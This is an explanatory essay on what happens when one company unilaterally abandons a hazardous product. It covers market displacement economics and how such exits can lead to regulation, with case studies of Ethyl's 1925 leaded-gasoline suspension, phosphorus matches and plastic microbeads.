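# What happens when one company unilaterally abandons a dangerous technology

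## How one company's withdrawal can change a market or a law

A unilateral withdrawal is a company's decision to stop making, selling or developing something hazardous while its rivals remain free to continue. Companies have done this with leaded gasoline, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, cigarettes and facial recognition software, and in 2026 two developers of artificial intelligence paused or delayed the training of their strongest models. The effect on the total hazard is hard to predict. Customers usually still want the product, and another company may sell it to them. But a withdrawal can also change what legislators believe and what companies lobby for, which can lead to a law that applies to every seller.

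The definition of withdrawal excludes recalls, bans and industry-wide agreements. In a recall, a manufacturer takes back faulty units but keeps selling good ones. A ban leaves neither the company nor its rivals a choice. In an industry-wide agreement, competitors act together. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes this collective self-regulation, which member firms undertake for the reputation of the whole industry, from the unilateral kind. A pause counts as a withdrawal, but the company announces it as temporary and gives a date or condition for resuming.

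Very few withdrawals are purely voluntary. Companies usually also face pressure from lawsuits, regulators or expiring patents. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for *failing* to ban a pesticide, arguing that it was too dangerous to the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) shows that companies routinely request such bans, because a ban on an older, out-of-patent product makes room for their newer, more expensive patented one. *There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe) attributes DuPont's exit from CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, partly to the threat of domestic regulation and fading profits.

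A company's withdrawal can still count as an example if its motives were mixed, but those motives affect how much change can be credited to it. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about oil fields that investors might buy in order to close. If a field was losing money, it would have closed anyway, so buying it changes nothing. Likewise, a company changes nothing by giving up a product it was about to drop.

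After a company leaves, four outcomes are possible. Rivals may replace its output, and where they take over its customers (market capture), the hazard continues with other suppliers. Rivals may also leave. A law may bind every company, and it counts as follow-on regulation if lawmakers or regulators adopted it after the withdrawal and partly because of it. Showing that causal link is much harder than showing that the law came later. Finally, the company may resume, perhaps on the date it announced or because staying out cost too much. One outcome can give way to another, as when rivals hold the market for ten years before a law forces them out.

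### How much of the output rivals replace

Displacement is the share of the withdrawn output that other suppliers replace. Economists usually can't observe it directly. Prest and colleagues point out that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more in response, no one can trace that half barrel to the closure. So economists calculate displacement from two elasticities.

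The rivals' supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which rivals raise their output when the price rises by one percent. It is high if they have idle factories or can build new ones quickly, and low if they are producing about as much as they can. The demand elasticity, ε, written here as a positive number, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. It is high if buyers can switch to a less hazardous product that does the same job well, and low if they must have the original.

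Now take a market of size Q in which the departing company supplied the share s. Its exit leaves a gap of sQ. The price rises by some fraction g until the gap closes, and it closes from both sides. Rivals, who were supplying (1−s)Q, add (1−s)Q × η × g. Buyers give up Q × ε × g. These two amounts must add up to sQ, which gives the price rise:

g = s / ((1−s)η + ε)

Displacement is the rivals' extra output divided by the gap:

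displacement = (1−s)η / ((1−s)η + ε)

*Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro, 2022) derives the same kind of price effect for a forced cut in Russian exports. For a very small supplier, s is close to zero and the displacement formula simplifies to η / (η + ε), which Prest and colleagues derive for a single barrel of oil. If the two elasticities are equal, rivals replace half of the withdrawn supply.

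Suppose the company had 40 percent of the market (s = 0.4) and ε is 0.5. If rivals have plenty of room to expand, with η = 2, then (1−s)η is 1.2 and displacement is 1.2/1.7, or about 71 percent. The price rises by about 24 percent, and the market shrinks by only 12 percent. If the only change is that rivals are near capacity, with η = 0.2, then (1−s)η is 0.12, displacement is 0.12/0.62, or about 19 percent, and the market shrinks by nearly a third.

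This is a linear approximation, which treats every response as proportional to the price change. It works well for small changes but less well for the sudden loss of 40 percent of supply. An exact solution of the same two markets, with constant elasticities, gives about 76 percent instead of 71 and about 24 percent instead of 19. The approximation is a little low here, but the difference is too small to matter when the elasticities are so uncertain.

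How long rivals have to respond matters more. Wachtmeister and colleagues assume that other oil producers can't respond within a year (η = 0) and respond only weakly after that (η = 0.13), while ε rises from 0.125 to 0.45. With these values, and with Russia exporting about 7.5 million of the 99 million barrels the world used each day, the formula gives no displacement in the first year and about 21 percent in the next two. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) models a tax on oil production that only the OECD countries, mostly rich ones, adopt. Producers elsewhere offset 16–37 percent of the reduction in the first five years and 58–82 percent by the end of the century, because the higher price leads them to explore for new fields. This is a policy of many governments rather than one firm's exit, but a single firm's rivals can also build new capacity.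 Measurements taken in the first year after a withdrawal will therefore tend to overstate the lasting reduction.

When one company stops producing oil, other suppliers will not replace every lost barrel, according to Prest and colleagues. Full replacement would require buyers to ignore the price altogether, or rivals to be able to expand without limit at the same cost, and neither is plausible for oil. The argument that quitting is pointless because someone else will fill the gap is stronger for a chemical that a dozen factories can make equally cheaply, or for software that costs almost nothing to copy.

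Displacement also measures units rather than harm. Prest and colleagues account for this by multiplying the number of replacement barrels by the emissions from each, and the same method works for other hazards. If rivals replace 71 percent of a product and their version is one and a half times as hazardous per unit, the total hazard rises by about 6 percent of the hazard the company withdrew. The break-even point is a version about 1.4 times as hazardous. Such reversals look rare for oil. Emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of the 1.53 million simulations Prest and colleagues ran, and their central estimates are that each withdrawn barrel cuts net emissions by 40 to 50 percent of what that barrel would have caused. The harm from substitutes must be counted too. Electric cars lower displacement by letting drivers stop buying gasoline, but on the US grid they still cause roughly a quarter of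 a gasoline car's emissions per mile.

The formula assumes interchangeable goods that sell at one price. That fits bulk chemicals better than shops or services, whose customers have habits and limited alternatives nearby. The formula does not apply directly to AI development, because a lab that pauses gives up development time rather than units of a product. The corresponding calculation starts from how far ahead of its competitors the lab was.

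### How a withdrawal can lead to a law

In theory, voluntary restraint can make a law *less* likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that restrain themselves just enough that consumers no longer find it worth organizing for political action. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested a similar idea in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking tougher rules, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. One company's exit falls far short of that, so it should not greatly reduce political pressure on the others.

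One company's withdrawal may make a ban more likely by giving the regulator evidence of what a ban would cost. A regulator considering a ban often doesn't know the cost of compliance. The companies do know, but those that call a ban ruinous have an obvious reason to exaggerate. A competitor that has already switched to a substitute is better evidence than any of their submissions. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) models this with two firms over two periods. One firm can use a cleaner technology more cheaply than the other. It adopts that technology before it has to, the government infers that compliance is affordable and makes the technology compulsory, and the leading firm profits in the second period from its rival's higher costs.

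In one of Denicolò's examples, both firms start with a dirty technology that costs nothing to run, and sell at a price of 0.33. In the less favorable case, the clean technology costs the leader 0.125 per unit and the rival 0.375. If the leader switches alone, its profit falls by 44 percent. Once a law makes the rival switch too, the leader earns 27 percent more than it did at the start and the rival earns 86 percent less. Even if a law is certain to follow, the leader gains overall from going first only if the period under the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period when it uses the clean technology alone, for instance because it lasts longer.

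Denicolò concedes that the conditions are restrictive. The government must have held off regulating because it expected the costs to be too high, and the leader must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise. The signal can also mislead. A firm with high costs may switch just to get the law passed if it values future profits enough, and the government may then regulate where it shouldn't. Still, real cases resemble the model. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its 1996 standard on it, while the industry's association fought the new rules. A company that abandons a product without selling a replacement gives a regulator no such evidence about cost.

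A company's withdrawal of a product may be evidence about its hazards. A manufacturer generally knows more than the regulator about what its product does, and few companies abandon profitable sales without a reason. The evidence is weaker if the product had already stopped making money. Perlman studied changes between 1996 and 2015 in the amounts of pesticide residue that US rules allow on food. After she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, the companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes, according to her university's policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2019). The pesticides may have been as dangerous as their makers claimed, but the makers had more reason to report the danger once a product no longer earned much.

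A company that withdraws can also stop opposing regulation. In October 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency strengthened the US program for reducing lead in gasoline, although all sides had expected the Reagan administration to weaken it. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, attributes this partly to public opinion and partly to the refiners. Many refiners had opposed limits on lead since the 1920s, but those that had already invested in making unleaded fuel now cared more about equal treatment than about deregulation. They had invested while a regulatory program was already running, so they were not abandoning lead voluntarily. A company that has left by choice has the same reason to stop fighting the rule, and possibly to start asking for it.

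Economists call this motive "raising rivals' costs". A company gains an advantage by supporting rules that burden its competitors more than itself. The original concept also covers private conduct such as boycotts and exclusive contracts. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive smaller ones out. Predatory pricing loses money now in the hope of profits later. When a rival's costs rise, however, it quickly cuts its output, so the large firm can raise its price or gain market share at once, even if the rival stays in business. A compulsory product standard may cost the firm behind it almost nothing. Even a rule that raises the firm's own costs can be profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

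A ban would add no cost for a company that has already paid to withdraw. But the company gains from a ban only if it still has something to sell to the customers who would be cut off. A manufacturer with a patented substitute should therefore have a strong motive to support a ban, while one that has left the market altogether should have almost none. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives examples of companies with a strong motive. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Chrysler, which had dropped much of its large-car range in the early 1980s, favored a higher fuel-economy standard while GM and Ford resisted.

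Puller also describes the opposite incentive, which is that a company may prefer not to develop a clean technology if it expects regulators to tighten the standard as soon as one exists. Analysts have accused carmakers in the 1970s of stalling for this reason. Regulators may also hesitate to set a standard that only one company can meet. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that setting a refrigerator standard at the level of the most efficient manufacturer would raise antitrust concerns. If a departing company's substitute is far ahead of everyone else's, that lead could weaken the case for the law it wants.

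Commercial interest is seldom enough to get a law passed, because it makes a poor public argument. Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* described an alliance that supplies a better one. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor illegally and want the legal sellers closed. Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission in 1983, had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, ready to teach regulators about costs. He was surprised to find that some of the industries that would bear those costs were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

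A company that has withdrawn a dangerous product can truthfully say that the product is dangerous and that it has given it up, while also expecting to sell more of the substitute once its competitors have to do the same. This mix of motives may even make the resulting law more durable. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue from a set of environmental cases that rules work best when they bring tangible benefits to the companies they regulate. They add that such rules tend to be stable because those companies lobby for them, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

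## Ethyl suspends leaded gasoline, 1925–1926

On May 5, 1925, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation stopped distributing tetraethyl lead, a poisonous liquid added to gasoline to prevent knock, the noise of fuel burning too abruptly in an engine. Knock prevented carmakers from building engines with higher compression, which get more work out of each gallon. Ethyl was the only supplier, so leaded gasoline disappeared from nearly all pumps. It returned the following year, after a federal committee reported no good grounds for a ban, and most American gasoline then contained lead for half a century.

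### The product and the deaths

Researchers under Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. Kettering later told a federal conference that iodine stopped knock at 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at 2 percent, but nobody could get enough of either. Tetraethyl lead worked at about one-thirteenth of one percent (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive, reports that treating a gallon cost only a penny, and that Midgley expected leaded fuel to take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

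In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found in the archives that one of the service's directors opposed a federal study because it might take a year, and preferred to rely on industry data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley answered that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in Dayton, Ohio, on February 1, 1923.

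In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly set up Ethyl to sell the additive. DuPont, which manufactured it, had an indirect stake through its shares in General Motors. By May 1925 motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline. The business was still small, with total sales equal to 2.5 percent of the 12 billion gallons that Kettering expected Americans to use in 1925 alone.

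Workers were dying at all three places that made or blended the additive. The two histories give different counts.

| Plant | Rosner and Markowitz | Kovarik |
|---|---|---|
| Dayton, Ohio (General Motors) | at least 2 dead | at least 2 dead, 40 in hospital |
| Deepwater, New Jersey (DuPont) | 4 dead, more than 300 poisoned | 10 dead |
| Bayway, New Jersey (Standard Oil) | 5 dead, 35 severely poisoned | 7 dead, 33 in hospital |

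Rosner and Markowitz took their death counts for Dayton and Deepwater from a list that labor activists began soon after the Bayway accident of October 1924. A DuPont manager told the 1925 conference that men had also died when the company started up a newer process, which may explain part of the gap.

At Bayway, more than 80 percent of the 49 workers died or fell severely ill within days, many of them with hallucinations. The additive entered the body through the skin as well as the lungs, and its early symptoms didn't look like ordinary lead poisoning. But these workers were exposed to the concentrated liquid. Drivers and garage workers encountered it diluted in gasoline at one part in 1,300, or as lead dust in exhaust. It was unclear from the deaths whether those exposures were also dangerous, and the companies relied heavily on the distinction between concentrated and ordinary exposure.

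They could also cite a government study. The federal Bureau of Mines had exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to the exhaust of an engine burning leaded fuel, 188 times over about eight months, and found no lead stored in their bodies. The bureau published this result the day after the fifth Bayway victim died. But General Motors had paid for the work, and Rosner and Markowitz show that the contract had come to require Ethyl's approval before publication. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and let no dust build up.

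New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and a number of other places banned the fuel after Bayway. The bans closed some large markets but left the rest of the country open. Ethyl withdrew about 17,000 hand pumps that filling-station attendants had used to add the concentrate, and moved the mixing to bulk depots. By May 1925 about 3,500 stations were selling the fuel. New York's ban lasted more than three years, outlasting the suspension, but it was largely forgotten by 1984, when the *New York Times* called Chicago's ban on leaded gasoline the first of its kind.

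### The suspension and the conference

On April 21, 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied poison gases during the war, warned a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would come on slowly. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the public or the government noticed. Two weeks later Ethyl stopped sales. E. W. Webb, an Ethyl executive, said the board had acted unanimously and without any pressure after learning that prominent scientists disagreed about the hazard. His claim that there was no pressure is hard to accept, since several bans were in force and a federal conference was about to meet. But no federal authority had ordered the company to stop, and none could have. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told the conference when it opened on May 20 that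 he had no legal power over the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate and publish, but for anything more he relied on the states, the cities and the company's assurances.

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who supervised the health of Ethyl's workers, presented the main evidence for the product. He had examined 30 men who had used or handled leaded gasoline, most of them for about two years, and found no sign of lead poisoning. He promised sales would end "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Midgley called the concentrate treacherous rather than dangerous, and said careful discipline of the workers had brought the risk under control. He added that as many as 2,000 mixing depots had operated without evidence of unusual harm. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that would stretch the nation's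 oil, and argued that only proven facts, not fears, could justify giving it up.

Henderson answered by calculating how much lead people would inhale on busy streets, where carbon monoxide made up about one part in 10,000 of the air. He estimated that exhaust from leaded fuel would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every liter of carbon monoxide. Someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 liters of street air over ten hours would therefore inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His half-milligram figure was an upper limit, since it assumed that no lead stayed in the muffler, but it left little margin for people who already absorbed lead at work. He also doubted that ordinary doctors would recognize cases of poisoning.

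Hamilton's argument didn't depend on a particular dose of lead. Lead accumulates slowly and seldom produces striking symptoms, and she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with a conscientious employer and medical supervision. She said that even if a company could control conditions inside a factory, nobody could control them across a whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute. Britain had replaced a solvent used on aircraft in the middle of the war, when it poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12.

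The two sides disagreed most about the burden of proof. Kehoe and Howard wanted sales to continue unless someone demonstrated harm, while Hamilton and Henderson wanted evidence of safety first. When a poison takes years to act, this choice nearly determines whether a new product stays on sale, because evidence of its harm can't exist yet.

The conference came close to asking for a halt. New York State's health commissioner proposed that a committee of experts report by January 1 and that distribution stop until then. Howard objected "most strenuously", and Webb said the wording implied a threat. The final resolution merely endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily. Grace Burnham, a labor delegate, did win agreement that only public money would pay for the investigation and that the results would be presented at a second public conference.

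### What the committee could and couldn't find

The study's design was good for its time. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports that the agency's doctors examined 252 men in Dayton, Cincinnati and two factories, almost all in October and early November 1925. Some Ohio firms were still using up their stocks of leaded gasoline despite the suspension. The doctors compared 77 drivers who used leaded fuel with 36 who didn't. Among garage workers and fuel handlers, they compared 57 who worked with leaded fuel and 21 who didn't. To check their methods, they also examined 61 men from factories with a known lead hazard. Only the physician who took the work histories knew which group a man belonged to. The others looked for symptoms, measured the lead in the men's feces, and counted red blood cells with the dark specks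 ("stippling") that lead can cause.

The two groups of drivers were practically identical, with stippling in 12 percent of each. The garage workers who handled leaded fuel had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who didn't, and the most exposed had absorbed the most, but none had detectable symptoms of poisoning. More than 90 percent of the factory workers had stippling.

Some of the study's limits came from its choice of subjects. All were adult men with jobs, so the study had no bearing on children, and half had been exposed for less than about two years. The study found no poisoning among 134 exposed men, but by the usual statistical rule, that result can't exclude a true rate of about 2 percent, which would mean an enormous number of poisonings if every motorist used the fuel.

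A more basic problem was that the situation Henderson feared didn't exist yet. Leaded fuel had never exceeded 5 percent of gasoline sales in either city. Both groups of drivers breathed the same street air, and hardly any of the traffic around them was burning lead, so comparing them couldn't show what would happen when all of it did. One committee member, Reid Hunt, tried to estimate exposure under those conditions. He relied on a test in Ethyl's laboratory in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik writes that independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than Hunt had expected.

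In its report of January 17, 1926, the committee found "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled it. But it conceded that it had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for continued research. The second conference adopted the report unanimously two days later.

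### The return of leaded gasoline

According to Rosner and Markowitz, production stopped for more than nine months, so it restarted in February 1926 or later. In *Ethyl Gas*, Sparks (1926) bitterly told readers of the communist *Daily Worker* that by September big signs at Standard Oil stations announced that Ethyl was back, and that the public could now relax because there had been an investigation.

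The terms were model rules that the Public Health Service presented to state health officers in May 1926. They limited the additive to one part in 1,260 of gasoline and restricted mixing to the main distribution centers. Manufacturers would have to ventilate their plants, test workers' blood regularly and take anyone with abnormal results off the job. Pumps would carry a notice that the fuel was for motors only. States could choose whether to adopt the rules. Some of the most useful changes had come before the suspension, including the end of the hand pumps and DuPont's rebuilding of its plant.

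Other fuels could also prevent knock. Midgley had told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, and Kettering dismissed the alternatives at the conference as impractical for the large volume of ordinary gasoline. During a break, Hamilton told Kettering that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline, and he offered her twice her salary to name one. Kovarik's research in company papers shows that General Motors had studied ethyl alcohol since 1916, and that a blend of 10 to 20 percent worked as well as lead. Standard Oil itself sold gasoline blended with benzol, a coal product now called benzene. Howard wrote privately in 1925 that such blends equaled or beat leaded fuel, and that Standard Oil's was too well established around Baltimore and Washington to replace.

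Historians disagree about how much this matters. Rosner and Markowitz accept that lead made the powerful modern car possible, and concentrate on how the companies influenced the science. Kovarik criticizes them for taking the industry's word that lead was necessary. He has shown that the companies' public denials were false, but not that a substitute could have supplied the whole country. A 10 percent alcohol blend would have needed 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year. But Ford told a committee member that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so the alcohol in a gallon of blend would have cost one to four cents, partly offset by the gasoline it replaced. Alcohol was plausible enough to deserve a proper inquiry, but the conference ruled the subject outside its remit. Nobody took up the same committee member's advice to keep searching for a less poisonous additive.

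Alcohol and benzol blends stayed on sale in some places, but Kovarik reports that about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead from 1930 to 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead on health grounds on February 23, 1972, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. By 1986 the phase-out had removed nearly all the lead, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than 75 percent, according to Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

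### What the suspension achieved

While it lasted, the suspension worked almost perfectly because Ethyl had no rival to replace the lead it stopped selling. But the amounts were small. At the average sales rate since 1923, the nine-month suspension kept about 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline off the market. Sales had been growing, so the actual amount may be two or three times higher. Leaded fuel later made up 90 percent of gasoline, and at that share and 1925 levels of driving, even 300 million gallons would last only about ten days.

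The suspension had a larger effect on the official record. It helped produce a publicly funded, carefully blinded study, a real improvement on the Bureau of Mines work, but it also set the terms on which sales could resume. Ethyl had promised to stop for good if someone proved harm, and a seven-month inquiry into a slow poison was very unlikely to prove it. The finding of "no good grounds" then served as clearance, and its warnings were not binding. Independent research stalled for about 40 years. Kehoe, funded by the industry, did most of the work on lead during that time, and in 1966 he assured the Senate that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem.

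A pause that ends with an official review can therefore leave a product better protected from regulation than it was before, if the review is short and no one is required to repeat it. Henderson had recognized this weakness in May 1925, when he called the lack of legal authority far more important than the question of lead. He gave Cumming a draft resolution asking Congress to let a federal agency investigate such substances, as one already could with food, but the conference left this request out of its final resolution.

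## Phosphorus matches and plastic microbeads: concessions followed quickly by a ban

Leaded gasoline had a single seller, who insisted that no substitute existed. By contrast, American match manufacturers in 1909 competed hard on price, and French factories had been using a harmless replacement for the poisonous phosphorus for twelve years. The Diamond Match Company, the leading American producer, held the US patent on the replacement. Diamond gave up the patent in January 1911, and fourteen months later Congress passed a tax so high that nobody could make the poisonous matches profitably. A century later, several makers of face scrubs promised to stop using plastic beads, and a federal ban followed three years after the first big promise.

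### Phossy jaw

The ordinary American match lit on any rough surface because its head contained white phosphorus. Workers breathed the fumes while mixing the paste, dipping and drying the wooden splints, and packing the boxes, and they carried particles to their mouths on their hands. Doctors generally believed the poison entered through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out, and the jawbone slowly died and drained away as pus. Doctors called the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw. Surgeons often had to remove an entire jaw, and some patients died. A New York surgeon had described nine serious cases in the 1850s.

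There were two harmless alternatives to white phosphorus matches. The safety match strikes only on its box, and few American factories made it. The other used phosphorus sesquisulfide and struck anywhere, like the poisonous kind. It came from France, where the government had a monopoly on matches, so it faced no domestic competitors and had to compensate sick workers itself. French officials saw these payments using up the profits, assigned experts to find a substitute, and banned white phosphorus in 1897.

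In the United States, an investigation by the economist John B. Andrews, published by the Bureau of Labor (1910), made the disease hard to ignore. Andrews was secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group led by reform-minded academics. The bureau's agents had visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found 16 definite cases, mostly by talking to managers and to employees at work. Andrews visited workers' homes around three factories and found 82.

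One of the three factories was small and had more than 20 serious cases in thirty years. Another was among the most modern in the country and had 40 recorded cases. In 15 of them, the worker had lost one or both jaws. Several people had died, one of them in June 1908. The third had 21 cases, six of them from 1909 alone. Some manufacturers had been claiming that the disease hadn't been serious in the past twenty years.

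These counts are minimums. Workers who learned what was wrong with them usually left at once, often without telling their closest friends at work. Others feared losing their jobs if they talked, and women who had married and changed their names were hard to trace. The counts also can't give a rate of illness, because nobody knew how many people had worked in the factories over the decades. But Andrews reported that 65 percent of the 3,591 people employed at the 15 factories worked where they were exposed to phosphorus. The figure was 95 percent for women and 83 percent for children under 16.

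### Why no manufacturer switched alone

A few years before the investigation, one company made thousands of boxes of a nonpoisonous strike-anywhere match and advertised the "new discovery" in its ordinary boxes. The public knew little about phossy jaw and didn't ask for the new match, which cost slightly more to make, so the company dropped it. A factory superintendent told Andrews he was sorry it was dropped, because it had been satisfying to make a match that wouldn't kill a baby who sucked on it.

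Andrews left this company's name blank. It may have been Diamond, given the patent, but he doesn't specify which compound the matches contained. Its president put the extra manufacturing cost at less than 5 percent. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches sold for about five cents, so the safe version would have needed a price increase of at most a quarter of a cent. Andrews judged that competition was too close for a manufacturer acting alone to bear even that. The trial gave regulators a manufacturer's own figure for the cost of the substitute. It also let Andrews test the industry's claim that such matches would fail in the American climate, and samples at least four years old still struck perfectly.

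The patent was a second obstacle for Diamond's competitors. Even if they were willing to pay for the ingredients, they couldn't use sesquisulfide without Diamond's permission.

Governments had the same difficulty as companies. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban once other countries adopted one. Sweden forbade its own people to use white phosphorus matches but let its factories export them, including to the United States. Seven European countries dealt with the problem in 1906 by signing a treaty at Berne that banned the manufacture, import and sale of these matches. Britain passed its own ban in 1908 and joined the treaty, after ten years of strict factory rules had failed to end the disease.

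*Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) describes an American version of this, in which no state wanted to act first and drive its match factories across the border. Congress was not thought to have the power to regulate manufacturing within a state, but it could tax, so the association's lawyers based their bill on that power. Russia had already shown that such a tax could work. It began taxing white phosphorus matches in 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905, and a year later only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus.

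### What Diamond gave up

Diamond gave up a patent before it gave up white phosphorus, so this was not a unilateral withdrawal in the ordinary sense. In 1909, while still using white phosphorus, the company offered in writing to let other manufacturers use its patented sesquisulfide on equal terms, but only if the law prohibited white phosphorus. According to a letter Moss found from the Yale economist Henry Farnam, Diamond began to cooperate only after the association had documented phossy jaw among its workers. Diamond had previously denied the cases, and its dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his job.

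In 1910 Diamond offered its competitors licenses to the patent, whose terms included rules on how they packed their matches. A representative of the independent manufacturers later told Congress that they had accepted "through fear of impending legislation." Diamond sent them revised terms in December, while the House was holding hearings on the bill. Early in January 1911 Diamond assigned the patent to a group of trustees, who asked President Taft to call on the company to abandon it. Taft did so, and the Patent Office canceled the patent on January 28.

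It's harder to say when Diamond's own factories stopped using white phosphorus. Five months before the tax took effect, *The "Cleanliness" Bill* (February 1913) reported that harmless matches were "now everywhere on sale". Most of the changeover therefore seems to have come in the two years after the patent lapsed, and for much of that time manufacturers knew that a law was coming or had already passed.

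The bill did not pass in the session when Diamond surrendered the patent. At the end of February 1911 the House wanted an inquiry first, partly into whether the substitutes were free of patents and secret formulas. This was reasonable to check, because competitors might still not know how to make a reliable match after the patent was canceled. The Daily People's *The Deadly Grip of Private Ownership* (1911), a socialist editorial, mocked it as concern for property.

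The House passed a new bill by 162 votes to 31 on March 28, 1912, as Voteview records, and it became law on April 9. *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (U.S. Congress, 1912) set the rate at two cents per hundred matches, which came to 10 to 20 cents on a five-cent box, or two to four times its price. The tax applied to matches made from July 1913, but factories could sell their remaining stock untaxed until January 1915. Imports became illegal in January 1913 and exports a year later. Without the export ban, American manufacturers could have done what the Swedish ones did.

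### Did the law serve Diamond?

Diamond was suspected of wanting the law to raise its rivals' costs. The charge was strong while the patent was in force, because a ban would have left every other manufacturer of strike-anywhere matches dependent on a license from Diamond, their largest competitor. The independents' testimony shows that they understood this. Diamond's offer to share the patent also took effect only if the ban passed.

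The cancellation answers most of the charge, because after January 1911 Diamond could no longer collect royalties or refuse anyone a license. The Bureau of Labor found that the new match required no expensive changes to equipment, and large manufacturers in Ohio and Pennsylvania had said they would gladly accept a uniform law. Diamond still gained protection from being undercut if it switched, as did every other manufacturer. Diamond may also have kept some advantage from its experience with the new compound.

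Diamond did remain powerful. In *United States v. The Diamond Match Company* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1946), it and several other match companies settled antitrust charges by accepting a court order. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the 1912 act, because the industry had already been concentrating for decades. The number of factories fell from 75 in 1870 to 37 when Diamond was formed in 1880, and to 16 by 1909.

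Moss takes a middle position on how much business controlled the reform. He thinks Diamond was important but depended on the academics who had found the cases, drafted the bill and pressed for it. The order of events supports him, since the association had its bill before Congress in June 1910, seven months before Diamond surrendered the patent. The surrender then removed the best argument against the bill.

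The law worked for match workers. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits both the reformers' campaign and the availability of a safe alternative. But the law covered only matches. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, found that three of the country's 57 fireworks manufacturers were using white phosphorus, and she recorded cases of the disease at all three. Children had also been poisoned by swallowing the fireworks, which looked like candy.

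### Plastic microbeads

Microbeads are solid plastic particles, less than five millimeters across and usually much smaller, that manufacturers added to face scrubs, body washes and toothpaste as a mild abrasive. Most were polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags. People rinsed them down the drain after a minute's use. Sewage plants were not built to filter out particles this small, and although they caught most of the microbeads, the rest flowed into rivers and lakes.

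The sampling that mattered most in American politics took place in July 2012. Marcus Eriksen of the 5 Gyres Institute, which campaigns against plastic pollution, and the chemist Sherri Mason towed a fine net across the surface at 21 sites on Lakes Superior, Huron and Erie. All but one of the samples contained plastic. The average was about 43,000 particles per square kilometer, and the highest count, downstream of two cities, was about 466,000. Many of the particles were colored spheres that matched the beads in commercial face scrubs in size, shape and composition.

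The survey's totals included every kind of small plastic, so they don't measure how much came from scrubs. An electron microscope showed that about a fifth of the smallest particles were not plastic but probably coal ash. The survey found the beads in the water but did not show that they harmed anything there. The case for harm rested on other research, which had found that fish and shellfish swallow small plastic particles and that plastic picks up pollutants such as PCBs. But the case for keeping the beads was weak as well, since their only function was to scrub.

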